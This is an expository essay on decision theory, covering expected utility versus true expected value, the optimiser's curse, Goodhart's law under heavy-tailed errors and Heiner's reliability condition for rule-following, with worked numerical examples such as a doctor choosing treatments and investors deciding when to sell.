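# Expected Utility, True Expected Value and Rule-Following for Agents Who Predict Badly

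## The agent's estimate and the true expected value

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will bring about. The agent gives each possible outcome of an act a utility, a number for how good the outcome is, and a probability, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is. It multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results to get the act's *expected utility*. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

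An agent can carry out all these steps correctly and still choose badly because its probabilities were wrong. Decision theorists, economists and moral philosophers have asked when such an agent would do better to follow a simple rule than to calculate. To answer, we need a way to measure "better". The obvious measure is expected value, but that phrase has several meanings, and the best act can depend on which one we use.

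### A doctor, a drug and four expected values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a gamble with equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20. Its expected value is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value falls to zero, so a person who wants only money should prefer the first gamble. Utility replaces euros when outcomes have no price, or when a second million matters less to someone than the first. Utility's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale.

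Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments. A drug either cures the patient, which counts as 100, or fails, which counts as 0. An older treatment never cures but always brings relief, which counts as 70. The doctor gives the drug a 90% chance of curing the patient, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, and she prescribes it. In fact the drug cures 60% of such patients, so its true expected value is 60, and the older treatment is better by 10. The doctor reasoned correctly from her estimate, but the estimate was wrong.

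"The expected value of the drug" can mean several things, as adding some detail to the example shows. Suppose the illness has a mild and a severe form, which are equally common and look alike to the doctor. The drug cures 90% of mild cases and 60% of severe ones, and this patient has the severe form. The one published trial happened to enrol twice as many mild cases as severe ones, but did not record which form each patient had, and 80% of its patients recovered. The doctor has read the trial, but she gives too much weight to a run of recent recoveries.

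The drug's *estimated expected utility* is 90, calculated from her own probabilities. A careful reader of the same evidence would put the chance of a cure near 80%, which makes the drug worth about 80. In the long run, the drug cures 60% of patients with this form of the illness, which makes it worth 60. Some philosophers would also speak of an objective chance, meaning the drug's physical tendency to work in this particular body rather than its success rate across many patients. We can assume that this is 60% too. The *true expected value* of an act is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that actually govern the cases the agent faces. Most people would say that it is 60 here, though there is disagreement about which probabilities those are.

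The last of the four figures belongs to a way of choosing. *Policy value* is the average result of a way of choosing over all the cases to which the agent applies it. A doctor who gives the drug to everybody with the illness cures 75% of them, so that policy is worth 75 a patient, while the older treatment for everybody is worth 70. Both of these policies are rules. A *rule* fixes the act for a whole class of cases and leaves out some features of the single case, here the form of the illness. (The game theorist Robert Aumann gave the name "rule rationality" to choosing rules by their average results.)

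Whether the differences matter depends on the alternative. If the older treatment were worth more or less than 70, the four figures would lead to these choices for the same patient:

| Basis for valuing the drug | Value | Older treatment worth 85 | Worth 78 | Worth 70 | Worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's own probability | 90 | drug | drug | drug | drug |
| The probability her evidence supports | 80 | older | drug | drug | drug |
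| Policy value of the drug for everyone | 75 | older | older | drug | drug |
| Frequency of cure in severe cases | 60 | older | older | older | drug |

The patient's actual result will be 100 or 0, not any of these figures. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives the example of an act with a 40% chance of a result worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3. Its expected value is 2 − 1.8 = +0.2, but the act can never produce that value, and it does harm more often than not. If the doctor's patient recovers on the drug, giving the drug was the best act as things turned out, even though at 60% it had the lower expected value.

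### Actual results and probable results

Consequentialists are moral philosophers who judge acts by their results. For more than a century they have disagreed over whether an act's rightness depends on its actual or its expected outcome, and Hooker still considers the question unsettled. One argument for the actual outcome is that a harm that happened matters more to people's well-being than one that only might have. An argument for the expected outcome is that nobody can follow an instruction to do whatever will in fact turn out best.

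G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell took opposite sides early on, and the philosopher C. D. Broad, in *The Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics* (1914), set out their quarrel. For Moore an act is right if its actual results are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. Should the drug have been about to cure this patient, a doctor who withheld it acted wrongly, however good her reasons. That sounds harsh, since nobody would blame her. Moore replied that blaming is a separate act with results of its own, and that it can be wrong to blame a person for a wrong act. (He also took human ignorance of remote results as a ground for keeping to established rules.)

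Russell distinguished the "most fortunate" act, which has the best results, from the objectively right act. He held that the objectively right act is the wisest one, the act that is probably most fortunate given the agent's information. He also held that a person acts rightly in a subjective sense by doing what he judges to be objectively right after an honest attempt to find out. Russell's later book *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also defines the right act by its likely effects "on the available evidence".

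Broad thought that Russell's theory was less clear than it looked. A proposition has a probability only relative to some selection of other propositions, and Russell had not said which selection to use, for example everything the agent believes or only the true beliefs. Broad's own reconstruction accepts the agent's factual beliefs, true or false, but requires true ethical premises and true principles of probability. For the doctor, this gives a figure close to the 80 in the table, because the correct rules of probability determine what follows from her information, however she applies them herself. Oddly, two doctors with different information could give the same treatment to the same patient, and one would act objectively rightly and the other objectively wrongly. Broad doubted that common sense has any such notion. The choice of selection remains open, and Hooker lists three candidates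 for what determines the probabilities: the agent's beliefs, the beliefs of people around the agent, and the evidence available at the time.

Broad also objected that the phrase "probably most fortunate" leaves unclear which act is right when one act's likeliest result is better than the other's but less likely to come about. The doctor faces this choice, between a probable cure and certain relief. At the true rate, the drug beats the older treatment in 60% of severe cases, so it is probably the most fortunate act, but its expected utility is lower, 60 against 70. A defender of probable results therefore has to choose between "probably the best" and "best on average" as the standard.

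Broad saw that mathematical expectation would remove the ambiguity, and he distrusted it. Why should the product of probability and goodness, and no other function of the two, measure anything in the world? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied a partial answer in 1944, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as three conditions on preferences among gambles:

- *Ordering*: the agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences do not run in a circle.
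- *The Archimedean condition*: if P is better than Q and Q better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- *Independence*: if P is at least as good as Q, it stays so when the agent mixes both with the same chance of R.

If an agent's preferences meet all three conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks gambles by the sum of p × u over their outcomes. Anyone who accepts the conditions is therefore committed to ranking gambles this way. The theorem is about preference, and it leaves open whether moral goodness can be measured on the same scale. It also takes the probabilities as given, like the odds on a die, but the doctor has to estimate hers.

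Nobody can foresee all the effects of one prescription, but if the remote effects do not favour one treatment over another, a doctor who knows the cure rates will still have more patients recover over a career than one who guesses. Broad therefore went too far when he argued, against Moore, that if rightness depends on everything that will ever happen, there is no reason to expect better results from conscientious acts than from stupid and biased ones.

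### Whether a coherent probability can be wrong

In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage sorted views of probability into three families. Objectivistic views hold that probability belongs to repeatable events such as coin tosses, and that only observed repetitions are evidence about it. Necessary views treat probability as a logical relation between propositions. Personalistic views, which Savage favoured, treat it as a measure of one individual's confidence that something is true, and allow two reasonable people with the same evidence to differ.

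His main reason applies to the doctor's case. If probability belongs only to repeatable processes, then "this patient will recover" has either no probability or a probability of 1 or 0, depending on whether she will. In that case nobody can work out which treatment has the higher expectation for her. *On rereading Savage* (2021) reaches the same conclusion by arguing that, because people bet on particular elections, they must have probabilities that are not long-run frequencies.

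Savage showed that if a person's choices among acts satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as though maximising expected utility by some set of probabilities. He called his theory "a code of consistency for the person applying it", rather than a system of predictions about the world, and inconsistency is the only mistake it can reveal. In one of his examples, a person thinks all 32 sequences of five coin tosses are equally likely, but also thinks four or more heads in five tosses is likelier than heads on the first two. The first opinion implies a probability of 6/32 for four or more heads and 8/32 for heads on the first two, so the person must revise at least one opinion, but the theory doesn't determine which. The doctor's 90% is consistent, provided that she gives failure 10% and acts accordingly.

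Following the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, Savage treated an unknown cure rate as another unknown that people can hold opinions about. The doctor assigns probabilities to the different rates at which the drug might work in a long series of similar patients, and she revises them as results come in. If she rules out no rate in advance, she can be confident that her opinion will settle close to the actual frequency. So the drug's 60% cure rate is a fact she has yet to learn, like the patient's blood group, and she isn't irrational for not knowing it.

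This requires an open mind, because if she starts out certain that the cure rate lies above 80%, no amount of evidence can move her below it. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) give the extreme case of a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his examinations, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise his ideas. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms and update by the rules, but he is still deluded. They conclude that consistency is too weak a standard for beliefs. They add that it can also be too demanding, since there is often too little information to support any one set of probabilities.

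Coherence is a severe requirement in some places. Savage's ideal person cannot be unsure of any mathematical proposition that a proof could settle. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a £100 prize for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. They are 181 and 457, and anyone who hesitates has departed from the model. Coherence is therefore an odd test of how well an agent will do in the world, since a person who is slow at factoring fails it and the student passes.

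In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, the economists Manski and Sheshinski (2023) assume that outcomes have objective probabilities and reserve the term "complete rationality" for maximising expected utility with those probabilities. They call an agent that maximises with other probabilities boundedly rational, using the term Herbert Simon introduced for choice by agents with limited powers of computation and prediction. They grant that this judgement cannot be made within Savage's theory, which deals only with what they call procedural rationality. Much of the disagreement is over the word "rational", since both sides could accept that the doctor is consistent and that her severely ill patients would do better on the older treatment. But consistency is not enough to show whether an agent should trust its own estimates, because that requires a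 measure independent of them.

A wrong probability does not always lower the true expected value of the agent's choice. Manski and Sheshinski calculate, for a choice between two treatments, the threshold probability at which both have the same expected utility. In the doctor's case, the patient ends up 70 points worse off than with the older treatment if the drug fails and 30 points better off if it cures her, so the threshold is 70 / (70 + 30) = 0.7. An error leads to the worse choice only when the believed and objective probabilities fall on opposite sides of this threshold. A doctor who believes the drug has a 90% chance of working when the true chance is 75% is wrong by 15 percentage points but still picks the better treatment. One who believes 71% when the true chance is 69% picks the worse treatment, which lowers expected utility by one point. The expected loss is the chance of picking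 the worse act multiplied by how much worse that act is, so the size of the error in the probability does not by itself determine it.

### The standard of success and the procedure for deciding

Even if true expected value is the right measure of the doctor's choices, it does not follow that she should calculate it when choosing. A standard of success ranks acts, or ways of choosing, by how good they are, while a decision procedure is the process an agent uses to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to arithmetic, where Peano's axioms are the standard for correct addition but nobody would use them to teach a child to add.

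*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies the distinction to expected utility. The principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts a rational agent chooses, given its beliefs and desires, but not how the agent arrives at those choices. A musician who stopped to compute the expected utility of the next note would ruin the performance. In one of the book's exercises, an agent can turn left, turn right, or first compute the expected utility of both. An ideal agent's probabilities already reflect everything that its evidence implies, so the computation would reveal nothing new and would only take time and effort. One of the two turns therefore has a higher expected utility than calculating. Habits and rules can thus be efficient ways to maximise expected utility.

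For less ideal agents, Hooker gives a longer list of reasons. People often do not know all their options, the possible results, or how good or likely those results would be. Finding out is sometimes not worth the time. Hooker gives the example of someone who spends months researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy and loses 45 minutes every working day by walking. People also miscalculate, especially in a hurry, and they underestimate harms to others when they themselves stand to benefit. And if everyone knew that others would break a promise whenever their own calculations favoured it, people would find it hard to trust one another. According to Hooker, nearly all consequentialists accept that the best procedure consists largely of dispositions to follow familiar rules, such as those against lying and stealing.

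Comparing procedures by their results in this way means comparing policy values. The doctor's prescribing habit has an average result, just as a drug has a cure rate. She can therefore consistently hold that expected value is the standard and that she would fall further short of it by estimating it than by following a rule.

### Which class the case belongs to

The 60% was the cure rate among severe cases. But the patient also belongs to the class of all people with the illness in either form, where the rate is 75%, and her age, weight and family history each put her in a further class with its own rate. The *reference-class problem* is that a single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and it is hard to see what would make one of those frequencies the probability for the case.

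Manski and Sheshinski discuss a practical case of this difficulty. The US National Cancer Institute's calculator estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from eight attributes, including her age, her history of biopsies and the number of close relatives who have had the disease. One American guideline recommends routine surveillance for women whose estimated risk is below 1.7% and something more aggressive for those above it. The calculator leaves out cancer among more distant relatives, the ages at which relatives fell ill, and heavy drinking. Including one of these may move a woman across the 1.7% threshold. The two estimates would then lead to different care, though both would rest on evidence about real frequencies.

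Choosing the narrowest class does not help. With enough features the class shrinks to one patient, whose cure rate is 0% or 100%, and the "true expectation" becomes the actual outcome, which was Moore's standard. A believer in objective chance can reply that the physical process fixes the probability of the single event, however people classify it. That is plausible for the decay of an atom but much less so for a patient's recovery. Manski and Sheshinski in effect take a middle position by letting the objective probability depend on what the decision maker can observe. Their planner sees only a person's public features and uses one probability, while a clinician who also sees private features uses another. Neither probability depends on anyone's opinion. This approach is workable, but it can reverse a verdict. If the doctor cannot tell the two forms of the illness apart, the relevant cure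 rate for her is 75%. The drug is then the right choice by five percentage points, and her mistaken belief that the rate is 90% does no harm.

If the objection succeeds, no one-off case has a single true expectation, so we can no longer claim that the drug was worth exactly 60 to this patient, or that 90% was the wrong probability for her in particular. But a doctor who announces a 90% chance of recovery for each patient in a long series is still badly miscalibrated if only 60% of them recover. We can also still compare policies, once we specify which cases they cover and which features of a case they depend on.

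Suppose the doctor instead tries to judge the form of each patient's illness. She gives the drug when she thinks the case is mild and the older treatment when she thinks it is severe, and she is right in a fraction q of cases of either kind. Her severe patients then average 70q + 60(1 − q), her mild patients average 90q + 70(1 − q), and all of them together average 65 + 15q. The rule "give everyone the drug" yields 75, so judging case by case beats the rule if she is right more than two thirds of the time. If she is right less often than that, she does better to follow the rule, even though the two forms of the illness do differ. This comparison doesn't require a true probability for any single patient. Manski and Sheshinski prove more generally that a uniform treatment can never beat individual choice when the choosers always pick the better option for each case, but that it can when they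 pick the worse one often enough.

However, a policy's value also depends on the class of cases to which it is applied. The figure of 75 assumes that half the patients have the mild form. In a hospital that receives only severe cases, the same rule yields 60, and giving everyone the older treatment becomes the better rule. For a doctor, the relevant class is a factual question about which patients arrive. The question is harder for a decision without a series of similar cases, such as whether a country should go to war, because someone must first decide which other decisions count as similar, and people who disagree about the war are likely to disagree about that too.

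## How prediction errors lead a maximiser to worse choices

The doctor compared two treatments and was wrong about one of them. An agent with many options makes some error about each, and these errors affect its choice. An option can rank highly because it is good or because the agent has overestimated it, so overestimates are more common at the top of the ranking than further down. A naive maximiser takes its estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, which makes it too optimistic about whatever it picks. Under some conditions it also makes worse choices than it would by following a simple rule.

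### The optimiser's curse

In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named this effect the *optimiser's curse*. They defined an option's true value as the expected value that an analyst with unlimited time, money and computing power would calculate. A real analysis only estimates this value. They had in mind cases like a $50,000 consulting project, where finding the true value might cost millions. An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors would average zero over many separate analyses of the same option.

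*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example. Three options are all truly worth 0. The agent's estimates have independent errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1. Each estimate averages 0, the true value, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. This average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, because more estimates give more chances of a large overestimate.

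This result doesn't require the options to be equal or the errors to be normal. Let C be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's, so C's overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. The errors don't affect which option is B, so B's overestimate averages zero. C's overestimate therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever the errors can give a worse option the highest estimate.

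When the true values lie further apart, a lucky error changes the ranking less often. With three options truly worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the right one 73% of the time. The original paper put the average disappointment in this case at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, raised the figure to 0.54 after Tim Nieman, of the firm Geomatrix Consultants, pointed out an error in their simulation. Even with true values of −2, 0 and 2, where the agent is right 92% of the time, the disappointment is still 0.21. (Smith and Winkler were not alone in noticing the effect. A statistician recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that he co-wrote a similar paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which came out a year after theirs and has had three citations since.)

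Disappointment also shrinks if the estimates share a source of error. Several plans for developing an oil field may all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. If the guess is too high, every plan looks better by a similar amount and the ranking hardly changes. But drilling also looks better relative to not drilling, because the value of not drilling doesn't depend on the guess.

### Ten options against a sure 1.00

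Suppose an agent faces ten options whose true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Its estimate of each option is the true value plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The agent could instead follow a rule to ignore the ten options and take an eleventh, which always yields 1.00. We can work out in three steps how the naive maximiser does.

1. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add up. The variance of the estimates is therefore 1² + 2² = 5, and their standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.236.
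2. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.539 standard deviations above the mean. The best estimate therefore averages 1.539 × 2.236 ≈ 3.44.
3. Real differences between the options account for only 1 of the 5 units of variance. With normal distributions this means that, on average, one fifth of an estimate is true value and the rest is error. The chosen option is therefore truly worth about 3.44 / 5 ≈ 0.69.

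| Way of choosing | Average true value |
|---|---|
| One of the ten at random | 0.00 |
| The highest of the ten estimates | 0.69 |
| The rule: always the sure option | 1.00 |
| The truly best of the ten | 1.54 |

The naive maximiser expects its pick to beat the rule by 2.44, and on average it loses to the rule by 0.31. Adding the sure option to its list hardly helps. It would take the 1.00 only if all ten estimates came out below that, which happens about 2% of the time, and its average would rise only to about 0.70. (An agent that divided its ten estimates by five before comparing them with 1.00 would not make this mistake.)

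Choosing by these estimates still beats picking at random. How much better it does depends on predictive skill, which we measure here by the correlation between estimates and true values. In the example, that correlation is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. With ten options, the true value of the maximiser's pick averages 1.54 times the correlation. The maximiser would match the rule at a correlation of 0.65, which it would reach if the standard deviation of its errors fell from 2 to about 1.17.

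A longer list of options would help too. With fifty options, the highest estimate averages about 5.03 and the chosen option is truly worth just over 1.00 on average. The agent's average disappointment grows from 2.75 to 4.02, even though it chooses better.

### When the highest estimate is still the best pick

In the example, the naive maximiser goes wrong only when it compares the ten options with the eleventh. Among the ten, picking the highest estimate is the best it can do. The options were alike beforehand and the errors are equally large, so a higher estimate always goes with a higher average true value. Options estimated at 3 are worth 0.6 on average, and those estimated at 2 are worth 0.4, so the agent still picks the better option on average, even though it gets less than it predicted.

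Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, makes the same point with an imaginary government office that runs trials of 2,000 health programmes. The programmes' true quality and the trials' errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A programme that scores 4 then has an expected quality of only 2, even though every trial is unbiased. Unbiasedness means that programmes of quality 4 score 4 on average. But programmes that score 4 have a lower average quality, because there are many more mediocre programmes that could have got lucky than excellent ones. So unbiased estimates can still be badly calibrated, if we extend calibration from probabilities to values. The programme with the highest score still has the highest expected quality.

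Businesses face this problem when they test several versions of a product and adopt the winner. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two mistakes, which are overestimating how well the adopted version will perform and adopting the wrong version. It measures the loss from a wrong choice as *regret*, the true value of the best option minus that of the chosen one. In the ten-option example, the regret is 1.54 − 0.69 = 0.85. Regret depends only on which option the business picks, and uncorrected estimates kept it lowest in the paper's simulations. Corrected estimates predicted the winner's performance better, except where the versions differed greatly. A company that has to adopt one of the versions therefore loses nothing by believing an inflated forecast, but it may lose a lot if the forecast leads it to pay to replace a version that already works.

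A rule can do better than the naive maximiser only if at least one of these assumptions fails. The rule may draw on information that the agent left out of its estimates, or the errors may be larger for some options than for others, or they may be biased towards certain acts.

### Information left out of the estimates

The known value of the sure option was information of this kind. Another example is a base rate, meaning how an act usually turns out in cases of a given type. Suppose that act A is better than act B by 1 on average, but that its advantage varies between cases with a standard deviation of 1, so that B is better about 16% of the time. The agent estimates the value of both acts in every case, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2. By following its estimates, it gains an average of 0.76 per case compared with always choosing B. On the same measure, tossing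 a coin would gain 0.50, always choosing A would gain 1.00, and always choosing the better act would gain 1.08. The agent's estimates contain some information about each case, but too little to make up for ignoring the fact that A is usually better.

Manski and Sheshinski prove part of this in general. If the errors for all acts are independent and have the same distribution, the agent is at least as likely to pick a better act as a worse one, so on average it does at least as well as it would by choosing at random. Their theorem does not guarantee that it does as well as it would by always taking the single act with the best average.

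A stronger guarantee holds if the errors are small. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than δ. The estimate for the best act is then at most δ too low, and the estimate for the chosen act at most δ too high, so the chosen act is at most 2δ worse than the best one. The maximiser is therefore sure to beat any rule that falls short of perfect judgement by more than 2δ. In the example with A and B, the rule falls short by only 0.08, so the guarantee would require errors below about 0.04.

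That bound concerns errors in the estimated values, but small errors in probabilities can also add up to large errors in value when an agent plans far ahead. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) consider an agent that gains between 0 and 1 at every step and counts each step slightly less than the one before. If each step counts for 99% of the previous one, the agent can gain at most 100 in total. If its probabilities for what will happen next are also never wrong by more than one percentage point, the upper limit on its loss is 99.5. They also prove that the worst possible loss is at least half of such a limit, so an agent that is nearly right about every step can lose about half of what it could have gained. If each step counts for only 90% of the one before, the limit is about 1.65 out of a possible 10. These are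 worst cases, and an ordinary agent with such small errors may lose very little.

### Errors of different sizes

When some estimates are noisier than others, a naive maximiser tends to pick the options with the noisiest estimates. In Neyman's next example, the office runs 1,000 trials with errors of standard deviation 1 and another 1,000 with errors of standard deviation 3. The programmes in both groups are equally good on average. The noisy trials produce nearly all the highest scores because their errors are larger, but only a tenth of a noisy score reflects quality, compared with half of a precise one.

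The highest of 1,000 draws lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best score in the noisy group is therefore about 10.2, but the programme with that score has an average quality of only about 1.0. The best score in the precise group is about 4.6, and the programme with that score has an average quality of about 2.3. An agent who ignored the noisy trials and picked the highest remaining score would thus more than double the true value of the maximiser's choice. This rule would still give a better result if the programmes in the noisy group were better by 1 on average, since the one with the best score would then be worth only about 2.0. The rule gives better results than maximising even though it uses less of the evidence, and this advantage does not depend on having a sure option.

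The office knows which trials are noisy. Suppose that an outsider sees only the scores and knows that half the trials are of each kind. A high score is then evidence of both a good programme and a noisy trial. By Neyman's formula, a score of 2 is about equally likely to have come from either kind of trial, and the expected quality is about 0.60. A score of 4 has about a 92% chance of having come from a noisy trial, and the expected quality falls to 0.53, so the option with the higher score is worse in expectation. A comment on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper in which Denrell and Liu reached a similar conclusion, that the apparent winner is predictably the wrong choice if reliability varies enough between options.

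### Errors that favour certain acts

Adding the same amount to every estimate does no harm because the ranking of acts is unchanged. But an error that raises the estimates of only some acts biases the ranking towards those acts every time. The usual example is self-interest, which leads people to underrate harms to others.

Suppose that breaking a promise is worse than keeping it by 1 on average, and that the difference varies with a standard deviation of 1. Breaking the promise is then the better act about 16% of the time. Suppose also that the agent overrates breaking the promise by exactly 2 in every case and makes no other error. It will break 84% of its promises and do worse by 0.60 per case than if it had kept them all. A perfect judge would gain only 0.08 per case over always keeping promises. A rule of always keeping promises therefore prevents a large loss and gives up only a small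 possible gain, even though this agent correctly ranks which promises are more worth breaking.

Minimum pension ages work in a similar way, as Manski and Sheshinski point out. Some people would retire too early because they give too little weight to their later years, and a minimum age stops them. It also stops people who have good reason to retire early, such as poor health. Whether the rule does more good than harm depends on the size of each group and on how much the first gains and the second loses, which governments seldom know.

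Statistical models can also be biased towards certain acts, even when no one has an interest in the result. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied the common practice of fitting a model to past data, using it to find a better policy, and using a model again to predict the improvement. Of the 55 papers they found in *Management Science* from the past decade that reported gains from data-driven policies, 53 relied on models in this way.

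Bastani and colleagues tested the practice on the problem of assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. Their simulated data closely resembled the real data, except that by design no assignment could do better than a random one. Yet the method predicted employment gains of around 60%, in line with the 22% to 75% in published studies. The published gains may still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the research teams set out to establish its gains by a method that does not depend on such a model. But a predicted gain of 60% from the old method was no evidence of a real gain, since the method could give the same figure when the true gain was zero.

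The usual safeguards do not remove the problem. A model can be accurate and well calibrated on past cases because its errors are small for the assignments that were common, but a new policy will often choose assignments that were rare. Where data are scarce, many statistical methods deliberately pull their estimates towards zero to avoid reading too much into a few cases. If a rare assignment is harmful, this makes it look better than it is, and the search for the best policy may select it. Fitting a second model to fresh data doesn't help if that model has the same bias. An agent can therefore have a good record of predictions and still be badly wrong about the acts its search selects.

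### What heavy-tailed errors change

With normal errors, large mistakes are very rare. Of the values that lie more than four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% lie more than five above it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains why this protects the maximiser. An extreme error and an extreme true value are each so improbable that a very high estimate usually combines a fairly good option with a fairly large error. An even higher estimate then means somewhat more of both. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

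A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, a very high estimate almost always belongs to an ordinary option with an enormous error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a result for each case, on the assumption that errors are independent of true values:

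- If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, then as the agent insists on higher and higher estimates, the average true value of the options that qualify returns to the average of all options. Extreme selection ends up no better than a random pick.
- If the errors have light enough tails, as normal errors do, and there is no upper limit to how good an option can be, the average true value of the options that qualify rises without limit.

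When errors are heavy-tailed, a little selection for high estimates still helps, but too much does harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the correlation between estimates and true values can become negative among the highest estimates, for example when errors follow a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. By the paper's rough calculation, even with an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

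As a crude example, suppose that an agent knows the true value of every option exactly, except that 2% of its estimates contain a large slip, such as a misplaced decimal point. Half of these slips are upwards and half downwards, and they range in size from 10 to 1,000. The true values again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With ten options, the naive maximiser's pick is worth about 1.39 on average. With a hundred it is worth only about 0.92, because there is a 63% chance that at least one option has an upward slip, in which case the maximiser picks an option with such a slip. With a thousand it is worth about 0. A longer list improved the choice when the errors were normal, but here it makes the choice worse. Discarding every estimate above 5 as too good to be true would raise the average to about 2.5 with a hundred options and 3.2 with a thousand.

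Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety if they depend on the option's true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives an example, restated here with the numbers used earlier. True values have a standard deviation of 1 and errors have one of 2, as with the ten options, but the agent now makes errors only about options truly worth between −1 and 1 and values all others exactly. When the errors were independent of the true values, an estimate of 20 pointed to a true value of 4. Now it points to a value of at most 1, because an ordinary option with a huge error is far more likely than an option truly worth 20. The agent's highest estimates therefore indicate lower true values than before, even though it has become more accurate about exceptional options.

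Dependence of this kind may well be common. One reader of the post objected that measures usually fail because they are applied in unfamiliar circumstances. For example, the number of smiling faces is a fair sign of human happiness, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the largest errors occur for the worst options, picking the highest estimate can be far worse than picking at random. This cannot happen in the limit that Kwa and colleagues describe.

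There is little direct evidence on which kind of error real agents make. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers roughly as people would. Developers train the language model to get high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and one reward model's scores on 16,000 ordinary texts were close to normally distributed. This suggests that the errors in the scores are light-tailed too, though the scores alone don't prove it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on how good the answers are.

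## Heiner's condition for barring an action

An agent that discards every estimate above 5 gives up some of its options and does better as a result. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner asked more generally when an agent gains by making an action unavailable to itself. An extra option can't hurt an agent that always picks the best one. But many agents are less competent than their problems require, and Heiner built his theory on this gap, which standard economic theory assumes to be zero. Such an agent may mistake one situation for another, or choose the wrong act even when it recognises the situation.

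### The reliability condition

Heiner's test applies to one action at a time and uses five quantities:

- π is the probability that the time is right for the action, meaning that nothing else the agent could do would be better.
- r is the probability that the agent takes the action when the time is right.
- w is the probability that the agent takes it when the time is wrong.
- g is the gain from taking it at the right time.
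- ℓ is the loss from taking it at the wrong time.

Araki (1990), in *Reliability of Decision Making*, a Japanese account of Heiner's theory, measures the gain and the loss against what the agent would get from its other actions. Barring the action therefore changes nothing except on the occasions when the agent would have taken it. With probability πr the time is right and the agent acts, which adds g. With probability (1 − π)w the time is wrong and the agent acts anyway, which costs ℓ. Keeping the action changes the agent's average result by

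πrg − (1 − π)wℓ.

The agent should keep the action if this is positive. Adding the second term to both sides and dividing by πwg gives the *reliability condition*:

r/w > [(1 − π)/π] × (ℓ/g).

The left side is the reliability ratio, which measures how well the agent tells the right times to act from the wrong ones. The right side is the tolerance limit. The economist Richard Langlois (1986) explains in *Coherence and Flexibility* that the agent's ratio must exceed this limit before the action does more good than harm. The limit is high if the right time to act is rare or if the loss from a mistake is large compared with the gain from a success.

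Suppose an investor can sell all her shares whenever she expects the market to fall. It is about to fall in one month out of ten, so π = 0.1. Selling in such a month saves her 10 units of utility, and selling in any other month costs her 5 units in missed gains. The tolerance limit is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. She sells before 80% of the falls, but also in 20% of the other months, so her reliability ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A second investor anticipates just as many falls but sells in only 15% of the other months, which gives a ratio of 5.3. Over 1,000 months, they do as follows compared with never selling:

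| | First investor (w = 0.20) | Second investor (w = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales before a fall | 80 | 80 |
| Sales in other months | 180 | 135 |
| Total gain | 800 | 800 |
| Total loss | 900 | 675 |
| Average per month | −0.1 | +0.125 |

Only the first investor should bar herself from selling, even though she is a fairly good judge. She is right in 80% of months with a fall and 80% of months without one. But months without a fall are nine times as common, so even a 20% rate of false alarms produces more bad sales than good ones. The rule "never sell" gives up the entire 1.0 per month that an investor who never made a mistake would gain by selling at the right times.

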